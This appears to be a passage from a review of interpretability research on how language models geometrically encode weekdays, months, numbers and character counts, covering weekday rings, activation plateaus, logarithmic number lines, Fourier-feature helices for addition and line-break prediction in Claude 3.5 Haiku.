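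SAEs don't help us tell whether the circle is continuous between the days. They split the years in much the same way as the weekdays, so we would expect separate elements for separate days either way.

### Signs of something between the days

Engels and colleagues found two signs of continuity in Mistral, although they remark that the days in their plots sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. First, in the clusters, the word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January. Second, they wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and recorded the activation at the day's name in layer 30 of 32. For each day, the activation for the early phrase was closer to the day before, and the activation for the late phrase was closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had the same effect.

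This is what a continuous ring of time would predict. But Engels and colleagues did not compare these shifts with those from phrases unrelated to time, or test whether Mistral uses the shifts to tell early from late. (Their interventions in calendar arithmetic, where changing the position on the ring changed the answer, concern the days themselves.)

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer. They then joined the seven resulting points, one for each day, with a closed spline, which is a smooth curve that forms a loop.

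They built a second curve from the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words combined. They took square roots of the probabilities, which turns the difference between two lists into an ordinary distance, and joined the averages for the seven answers with a spline, as before. This curve was also a loop, because Llama gave most of the probability to one day and most of the remainder to the days next to it. Distances along the two loops matched closely (r = 0.99). Straight-line distances between the activations matched distances along the output loop less well (r = 0.89).

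Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the activation from one day to another in 50 small steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. When they took a straight line across the ring, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Outputs along the curve also stayed nearer to the loop of natural outputs than those along the straight line (total deviation of 0.34 against 0.93). They also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it move smoothly along its own loop. These activations followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42).

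These results show that the curve is a better route between days than the straight line, and that the order of the days around it affects the output. They are weaker evidence about the points between days. The correlation of 0.99 uses only the distances between the seven days themselves. The smooth transitions do involve points in between, but Wurgaft and colleagues created those points by interpolation, so the transitions don't show whether Llama ever produces such activations by itself.

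### Seven regions of low sensitivity

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied that question by fitting the same kind of spline through the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They then measured how strongly the rest of the model reacts to a small push at each point on the curve.

This test builds on an experiment by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the activation just after the first layer and moved it gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The model's output hardly changed at first, then switched quickly. The regions where the output hardly changes are called stable regions or activation plateaus. They don't exist in untrained models, and the boundaries between them become sharper with training and model size.

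Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found similar plateaus in six models and interpreted them as a form of error correction. A model that packs many features into one space has to suppress the slight interference between them, so small disturbances to its normal activations should have little effect. If so, these activations should lie on plateaus, and an artificial point between two natural activations is more likely to lie on a slope.

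Gupta and colleagues used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days. They steered at the day's name in layer 2 and measured the effect in layer 28 at the final full stop, where the seven names together had only a 2% probability of coming next. The probability was 74% at the answer position in Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. The difference matters because a question whose answer must be a day might itself force the model to select one of the seven.

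With equal steps around the ring, the activations in layer 28 barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. Gupta and colleagues then calculated the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate in layer 28 responds to a tiny change in each coordinate in layer 2. The overall size of its entries measures the sensitivity at a point without favouring any direction. On a map of the ring and its surroundings, Llama's sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity stretched outwards from the centre like the spokes of a wheel.

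The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the push | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

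All three models are more sensitive in the gaps to pushes along the ring. For all directions together, the difference is 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and practically zero in GPT-2 XL. The extra sensitivity in GPT-2 XL is therefore confined to pushes that change one day into another, whereas we might expect it in every direction if the gaps were simply unfamiliar to the model.

The staircase could also be a side effect of there being seven words for the days, because steering around the ring strongly changes the scores of those words even where their probabilities are tiny. Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 day-name tokens from the output and measured again. The total change fell considerably, but the seven peaks remained, and they also appeared in random sets of other words.

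The sensitivity map suggests discrete states but doesn't prove them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. Heimersheim co-authored all three of these papers on plateaus, so the interpretation needs support from other groups. The spline is also only one way to join seven points, and another curve might pass through less sensitive regions. The case for discrete states depends on whether any text puts activations in the gaps between the days.

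### Late nights, rainy days and uncertain flights

The time of day is the obvious candidate for filling the gaps between days on the circle. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 clock times and all seven days, and recorded Llama's activation at the day's name. Llama clearly encoded the time, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring. The activations varied most along a direction that followed the clock and lay at 88° to that plane. The plane missed 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours.

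The remaining 0.2% behaves as Engels and colleagues reported. Early times move the activation towards the previous day, and late times move it towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. If the angle measured time, a full day would span about 51°, and 11 p.m. would be about 24° past noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

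A small shift could still matter if the model used it, so Gupta and colleagues tested this by steering. They calculated Llama's average predicted hour for prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the ring encodes time, moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day should shift the prediction by up to 12 hours. The prediction moved by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large move from "early" towards "late", along a direction outside the ring, made the predicted hour 1.1 hours later, and the opposite move made it 1.8 hours earlier. Llama therefore has a usable representation of the time of day, but it isn't in the gaps between days on the ring.

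Gupta and colleagues tested whether a point between Monday and Tuesday could instead mean "Monday or Tuesday". They used 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the two days and the balance between them. As the balance became more even, the activations at the final full stop moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt named one day with certainty. When the prompt favoured the other day, most activations (76–95%) lay along the line from the centre to that day. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

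This is convincing for days that are two or three apart, but neighbouring days are a better test of continuity. The arc from Monday to Thursday runs through Tuesday and Wednesday, so we wouldn't expect to find "Monday or Thursday" on it even if the ring were continuous. For neighbouring days, the two spokes were too close together for the groups to separate cleanly.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues checked whether any activations fell in the gaps between days. They took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and the rest to see where the activations fell. The gaps at first appeared full, because the activations for a single day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the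 radius apart.

The researchers then replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. Most of the scatter therefore came from the context, which moves the whole ring without turning it. An activation that seems to lie between Monday and Tuesday is usually a Monday activation on a ring that has shifted.

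However, every excerpt ended in the name of a day, so this search could not have found the word "weekend", which Engels and colleagues saw between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. A position between two days can evidently have a meaning when the language has a word for it. But "weekend" adds only one point to the ring, and a continuous scale would need many.

### Why steering near the output looks smoother

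Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth transitions in Llama, and Gupta and colleagues saw a staircase in the same model. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used, so the wording of the prompts doesn't explain the difference. Steering at the day's name in layer 2 again produced a staircase, but steering at the answer position in layer 28 produced a smooth change.

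Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, offer an explanation based on experiments with GPT-2 Large. They moved activations gradually from one prompt's value to another's and recorded the effect in every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary between them a little sharper. The plateaus vanished when they held the MLP outputs fixed, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

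A simplified example shows how small effects add up. If each layer changes x, the position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), to 3x² − 2x³, a point 30% of the way to Tuesday moves back to 22% after one layer, 12% after two, 4% after three and 0.5% after four. A point at 70% moves towards Tuesday in the same way, and between the two days only the midpoint stays still. Real layers are gentler, but there are 26 of them between layer 2 and layer 28. After layer 28 only a few remain. The final step calculates each word's score as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so a gradual change in the activation gives a gradual change in the probabilities.

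The two experiments also steered different activations. The activation at the day's name represents the day in the question, and changing it in the early layers gave the matching new answer about 70% of the time. This had stopped working entirely by layer 22, presumably because the model had already moved the information elsewhere. Steering at the answer position had no effect until layer 18 and succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31. The ring that Wurgaft and colleagues followed therefore represents answers. Steering to a point between Friday and Saturday on it splits the prediction between the two days, but this doesn't show that the model has a concept of a time between them.

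### Discrete states in circular order

The weekday activations form seven separate clusters, as they would for an unordered category, but some clusters are closer together than others, and they are arranged in a ring. Gupta and colleagues checked this in the full activation space, to avoid the distortions of a projection. For each ring they fitted, they looked for the shortest closed route through the averages of the seven clusters. If the days were unordered, any of the 360 possible routes could have been the shortest, but the shortest was always the calendar order. The weekdays therefore have the geometry of a ring, but there is little evidence that they have its topology, which would require the activations to form a continuous loop.

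This also affects the argument about whether features are single directions. If an uncertain Monday points in the same direction as a certain one but with a smaller magnitude, the data fit seven one-dimensional features whose directions happen to be arranged in a circle. Their order could come from the statistics of the training text. All of this is compatible with the older hypothesis that features are single directions, so the weekday ring is a weaker counterexample than it first seemed. Defenders of that hypothesis would still have to explain why interventions on the whole plane work so well in calendar arithmetic.

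The result may not extend to other rings and curves. Gupta and colleagues point out that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. For weekdays, the result means that if separately trained models all have a weekday ring, they share the order of seven states, which is much less than a shared model of continuous time.

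## What shapes do numbers, years and counts take?

The seven weekdays can sit far apart on a ring, but numbers have many more values, and each number has several properties that matter in text. For example, 37 is slightly larger than 36, is odd and ends in 7. A line suits a number's size, and a ring suits its last digit, which repeats every ten numbers. A model can use both, because one activation can hold a line in some directions and rings in others.

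### Years and sizes along a line

Early evidence for number lines came from facts about people and places. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran names through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the activation at the last token of each name. Linear probes fitted to these activations could predict a date, or a latitude and longitude. Heinzerling and Inui looked for a more compact code in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), noting that the earlier probes drew on 50 to 100 principal components.

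Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B for six properties, including birth year, population and latitude, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They then used partial least squares to predict the model's answers from its activations at the person's or place's name. Seven directions in the activations were enough to predict the birth years it gave with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The R² for elevation was 0.43, and for the other five properties it was at least 0.79.

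Heinzerling and Inui also steered along single directions. Llama correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year, but larger and larger pushes in one direction changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and eventually 2012. Across 100 people not used to find the direction, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated year was 0.84. This supports a *monotonic* code, in which moving one way along the direction always raises the value, but it doesn't show whether the values are evenly spaced. When the researchers pushed the population of Zittau, a small German town, the answer jumped from 40,000 into the millions and then to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. They suggest that the model may favour the last two figures because they are common in text as the populations of China and the world.

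Pushing along the direction for one property also changed the model's answers about others. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.58 for the other properties and 0.85 for the intended one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they were 0.53 and 0.65. Some of this overlap is expected, since somebody born later probably also died later. But Heinzerling and Inui think the smaller model may place many quantities on one general scale from small to large and use the context to turn a position into a year or a height.

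### Even steps or equal ratios

Numbers that lie in order along a line can be spaced in different ways. The step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as long as the step from 10 to 100 if the spacing is even, but the two steps are equal if it is logarithmic, which gives small numbers more room. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing in six models. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, wrote prompts that led the model to repeat a given number, and projected the activations at the last token onto the first principal component. They then estimated β, the factor by which the step grows from one power of ten to the next, which is 10 for even spacing and 1 for logarithmic spacing.

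As a control, they repeated the procedure with random strings of letters that took up about as many tokens as the numbers. The order columns below give the rank correlation between position on the line and the number's size (or, for letter strings, a value that grows with length).

| Model | Order, numbers | β, numbers | Variance along the line | Order, letters | β, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
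| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 60% | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 31% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 44% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 48% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 35% | 0.57 | 0.47 |

In every model, the numbers are far closer to a logarithmic line than to an evenly spaced one, although in Llama 3.1 they were so poorly ordered that β means little. In Pythia, however, letter strings produced almost the same order and the same β as the numbers, so its line may reflect the length of the text. A number's logarithm rises with its digit count, and a test built on powers of ten cannot easily separate the two.

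Cacioli's preregistered study, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), addressed this problem more directly. It placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in ordinary sentences and compared the distances between their activations with two predictions, the plain difference between the numbers and the difference between their logarithms. It did the same for durations and lengths. The logarithmic prediction fit better in all 96 combinations of model, type of quantity and layer, in versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama's best-fitting layers, logarithmic differences explained 83–88% of the variation in the distances between numbers, compared with 14–32% for plain differences. The logarithm also explained more of the pattern than the number of digits did (55–63% against 8–15%).

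Other researchers had fitted linear probes and concluded that the code was evenly spaced. Cacioli argues that both results can be right, because a probe only has to recover the value, which it can do from a curve that is nearly straight over short stretches. Results from AlQuabeh and colleagues support this. When they replaced PCA with partial least squares, β for Llama 2 rose from 0.83 to 2.62, because the method stretched the line towards the evenly spaced labels it was fitted to.

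A model may place quantities along a clear logarithmic line but make little use of that line when comparing them. Cacioli steered along the direction for size while the models compared two quantities. This had 4.1 times the effect of a push in a random direction in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, but only 1.2 times the effect in later layers, where the pattern was strongest. Both models also compared durations and lengths no better than chance, even though they spaced these quantities logarithmically.

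A logarithmic line would be poorly suited to addition, because adding the positions of a and b gives log a + log b, which is the position of a × b. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns in the activations only if the lines fitted badly. They did not, so the study doesn't show what else the activations contain.

### Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100

Many of the remaining patterns repeat. A Fourier feature of period T places the number n at the point

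(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

which returns to its starting position every T numbers. With T = 10, each number is a tenth of a turn past the one before, so the angle gives the last digit. With T = 2, the sine is always zero and the feature has just two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd. The table gives the angles for 37 and two other numbers.

| Component | 37 | 47 | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
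| T = 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° |
| T = 5 | 144° | 144° | 216° |
| T = 10 | 252° | 252° | 288° |
| T = 100 | 133.2° | 169.2° | 136.8° |
| Line | 37 | 47 | 38 |

The numbers 37 and 47 agree on the three fast components and differ on the slow circle and the line. The numbers 37 and 38 nearly agree on the line and the slow circle, where they are 3.6° apart, but they differ on the fast components and are on opposite sides at T = 2. The slow circle alone could identify every number from 0 to 99 if the model could read angles perfectly. With some noise, it can only narrow the answer to a range of nearby numbers, and the fast components then determine which one is right.

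Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2 XL. They trained the model further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new questions correctly. Then they measured how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs raised the score of each possible answer. For 15 and 93, some outputs favoured all numbers close to the correct answer, 108, while others favoured all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. Written as sums of waves, the scores had strong components with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five steps, so it also sorts numbers by their remainder after division by 5. The five strongest waves were enough to single out 108.

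To test whether the model needed these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. Removing the slow waves from the MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 35.9%. Typical errors were 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was usually still correct. Removing the fast waves (periods of about 10 or less) from the attention outputs reduced accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. The opposite filters had little effect, leaving accuracy at 99.1% and 98.1%. In this model, therefore, the MLPs mostly supplied the approximate size of the answer, and attention did more to determine the exact number.

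The model learned the waves during ordinary training, and its number embeddings already contained them before it saw the addition questions. An identical network that started from random weights and saw only those questions did not develop the waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its mistakes were often off by one. Giving a smaller untrained network number embeddings from ordinary training, and keeping them fixed while it trained, raised its accuracy on addition from 54% to 100%.

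Levy and Geva, in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), described the repeating part as digits instead of waves. They trained a separate circular probe for each digit of a number. Each probe maps an activation to a point on a circle, and the point's angle gives the digit. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, the probes recovered every number in the validation set. Probes for Llama 3 8B also worked on some numbers written as words, although their training data included no such words. In layer 14, they correctly decoded 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty".

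The two descriptions are the same for the last digit, since both use a circle of period 10, but they differ for the tens. From 39 to 40, the position on a circle for the tens digit jumps by 36°, whereas a wave of period 100 advances by 3.6°, as it does at every other step. A digit code also has no number line, so it doesn't place 39 near 40. Size explains most of the distances between activations, which suggests that digits are only part of the code.

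A strong wave in the embeddings doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at the same periods in a count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a network whose embeddings had a strong wave of period 10, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from them. Filtering and patching therefore provide better evidence that a model uses a wave than a list of periods does.

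### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the line and the circles in one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models released between 2021 and 2024, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly and Llama 98%. The formula for the activation at the number a is

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

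with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C assigns a direction in activation space to each of the nine terms. A line and a single circle together would make a helix, like the thread of a screw, with the number rising along the axis as it turns. Here four circles turn at different speeds along one axis, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

They chose the periods partly from the data and partly by assumption. A Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 359 showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they included one more number, although later tests confirmed that the model used that period. They added 100 because its wave was strong and because people write numbers in base ten. To fit C, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, ran a linear regression on the nine terms, and mapped the result back to the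 full space.

The researchers tested the fit with activation patching. Suppose GPT-J is completing "12+47=". They replace the activation at 12 with the helix's nine-term approximation of the activation for 37, and measure how much the score for 84 rises. If the helix keeps everything the model needs, the score should rise as much as it does when they insert the real activation for 37. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer for the helix and several alternatives, each with eight or nine dimensions. The table also includes five other tasks.

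| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

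For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the effect of the real activation. Its circles alone, without the line, reproduced 82%, while a polynomial, which can bend but doesn't repeat, reproduced 37%. The helix also did better than the first nine principal components, a demanding comparison because they capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can. Deleting the helix from the activation damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so nine terms are not flexible enough to fit any pattern whatever.

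In the table, principal components beat the formula on division, multiplication and the small equation, so GPT-J's numbers have further structure that these tasks use. The formula also covers only numbers below 100. GPT-J's first principal component is nearly a straight, evenly spaced line from 0 to 99 and then breaks sharply at 100. This even spacing is hard to reconcile with the logarithmic spacing that Cacioli found in other models. The range from 1 to 99 covers almost two of the three tenfold steps between 1 and 1,000, which is too wide for a logarithmic curve to look straight.

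Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked for continuity. They fitted the circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same plane. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Weekdays can't be tested this way, because there is no eighth day to place between two others. The experiment used only whole numbers, so it doesn't show that the model has a place for 92.5.

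### Adding by turning a clock hand

Circles make addition possible by rotation. If a has the angle α = 2πa/T and b has the angle β = 2πb/T, then the angle for a + b is α + β, and its coordinates are

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

In the sum 37 + 47, both numbers are at 252° on the circle of period 10, with coordinates (−0.31, −0.95). The formulas give (−0.81, 0.59), the point at 144°, which represents the digit 4. On the circles of period 2 and 5, the result is at the positions for even numbers and for a remainder of 4. On the slow circle, which has period 100, it is at 302.4°, the position of 84. No separate step carries the one from the units to the tens. The numbers 84 and 184 share a position on the slow circle but have different positions on the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons in GPT-J whose effect on the answer has a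 period of 200.

This method comes from much smaller networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied transformers that learned only modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) recounts, their main example had one layer and added numbers modulo 113. Such networks first memorise the training examples, then much later suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotating around a circle. The rotation mechanism grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and the sudden improvement came when training removed the memorisation.

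*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these networks used between three and eight frequencies, that their method was later named the "clock", and that other training settings produce different mechanisms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recovers the same method for modular multiplication by relabelling the numbers. Earlier analyses had found no simple pattern there because they kept the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 adds the exponents to give 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore multiply by rotating around a circle of exponents.

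Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that ordinary language models also use the clock, and they traced the steps in GPT-J:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt.
2. The MLPs in layers 14–18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19–27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

At some layers of GPT-J, patching in a nine-term helix for a + b restored the right answer better than patching in 27 principal components. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough for the model to solve 80% of the addition problems. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and replacing those inputs with fitted waves preserved about three-quarters of the performance.

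Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J performs the crucial step in these formulas, multiplying cosines and sines of the two numbers. They showed that the inputs and the output are circles, but some other methods would also produce this pattern. One-layer transformers can also add numbers with circles by a method called the "pizza", which combines them differently. The helix for a + b also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into separate groups for different periods. The model also uses these neurons for calendar questions.

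GPT-J probably adds with four circles instead of a line because a line isn't precise enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, but when they added numbers by adding positions along it, fewer than 20% of the results were closest to the right answer for sums up to 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Its mistakes also fit this explanation. Of its wrong answers, 46% were too low by exactly 10 and 28% were too high by exactly 10, so it usually had the last digit right.

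The same kind of code appears outside arithmetic. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained sine-wave probes on numbers in ordinary text. The probes read most of the numbers correctly in nearly all layers of six models.

### Counting characters on a rippled curve

Models also keep track of quantities that never appear in the text as numbers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, as many emails and older documents are. To predict a break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. But its input is tokens, which don't come with a character count. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by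 the third line Haiku predicted the breaks reliably at every width.

The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a long curve that twists through six dimensions, which hold 95% of the variation. A linear probe still recovers the current count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, even though the curve is not a straight number line. A close relative of a sparse autoencoder, trained on the same model, splits the curve into ten overlapping features. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, so larger counts are represented less precisely, much as they are on a logarithmic line.

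*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* confirms by intervention that Haiku uses the curve. In one prompt, where the line had reached 42 characters, moving the activation to the position for another count, only within the six dimensions, changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the six dimensions greatly affected the model's predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

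The twists help the model tell similar counts apart. A straight line would have to be very long to leave enough space between 150 counts, and the model's rescaling steps limit how long an activation can be. Giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth is a compromise, because it fits a lot of length into a small region.

A simplified example shows the gain. If we spread 150 counts around one circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.04 apart. If we instead combine two circles of equal size, one that turns once over the whole range and one that turns five times, and keep every point at distance 1 from the centre, neighbours are 0.15 apart, more than three times as far. However, counts 30 apart move closer together than before, because they have the same position on the faster circle. In Haiku, this side effect appears as "ringing", where the similarity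 between two counts falls as they move apart, then partly recovers. The real curve is open and less regular, but a sum of waves describes it almost as well as principal components do, accounting for at most 10% less of the variation. Ringing also follows from a more general mathematical argument about fitting many similar points into few dimensions.

To detect the end of a line, Haiku uses attention to compare this curve with a second one, which represents the line width at the previous line break. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a vector from that token and a vector from the current token each by learned weights, then taking the dot product of the results. In a few "boundary heads", these weights rotate the character-count curve relative to the line-width curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

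For a single circle, let the count i have the angle ωi and the width k the angle ωk. If the head moves the count forward by ε characters, the dot product is

cos(ω(i + ε)) cos(ωk) + sin(ω(i + ε)) sin(ωk) = cos(ω(i + ε − k)).

This is largest when i = k − ε. With ε = 5, the head responds most strongly at 35 characters if the width is 40, and at 75 if the width is 80, so one rotation works for every width. A straight line could not do this, because the product of two positions on it keeps growing with the count instead of peaking near the line width. The calculation is the clock method with subtraction in place of addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't locate the multiplication, but here it comes from the dot product, which multiplies its two inputs.

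A single boundary head is too imprecise. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku combines several heads with different rotations, and their outputs add up to a new curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Later layers represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranks a position that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91% of the time.

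The researchers used this account to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that count characters also respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs came mainly from code and tended to draw the most attention away from the previous line break.

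## Does the model calculate with the circle?

GPT-J adds numbers using circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, and in several models the months lie on a circle of period 12. The clock method could therefore answer "What month is six months after August?" in one step. If January is at 30° and each month is 30° past the one before, August is at 240°. Adding six months rotates this by 180° to 60°, the position of February.

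But the ring may only represent the month named in the prompt, while the model finds the answer by some other method. To find out whether the model calculates with the ring, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation and compare the result with the result they would expect from each method.

### Replacing August with October

Engels and colleagues wrote 144 month questions ("Four months from January is") and 49 weekday questions ("Two days from Monday is"), and counted the month or day with the highest score as the model's answer. Llama 3 8B got 143 of the month questions and 29 of the weekday questions right, and Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. GPT-2 got 10 and 8, about what guessing would give, even though it has rings for both months and weekdays, so a ring is not enough for calendar arithmetic.

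For the two larger models, the researchers found the ring at the word for the day or month. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a circular probe like the one Levy and Geva used for digits, with the days or months evenly spaced around the circle.

Suppose the question is which month comes six months after August, and the researchers want the model to treat August as October. They calculate October's ideal point on the circle and put it in place of August's. Because this point doesn't come from a run of the model, it carries no other information about October. They also set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all the questions, because the rest of the activation might also encode August. If the intervention works, the model's preference moves from February to April.

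Engels and colleagues tried every alternative day or month for each question, for a total of 294 weekday and 1,584 month interventions. In early layers, replacing the point on the ring had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day or month. Two dimensions therefore carry most of the information about the day or month that later layers use, especially for weekdays. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy this information to the last token of the prompt.

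Changing the ring usually had a larger effect than replacing all five principal components, although the ring's plane lies within the space they span. This comparison is biased toward the ring, because the researchers left the rest of the activation unchanged when they replaced the five components, so traces of the original month could remain.

The weekday plane that a sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral also worked. With a circle fitted in that plane, the new answer scored on average 2.01 higher than the original, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary circular probe. But when the researchers used both probes in layer 6 without refitting them, the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the ordinary probe's lead disappeared. The autoencoder's plane may therefore be closer to the one Mistral uses.

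In another test, Engels and colleagues moved the point in layer 5 of Mistral across the plane, from the centre out to twice the normal radius. The angle largely determined the answer. Tiblias and colleagues impaired performance by adding noise to a few such dimensions. Together, these results are good evidence that models get the day or month from the ring.

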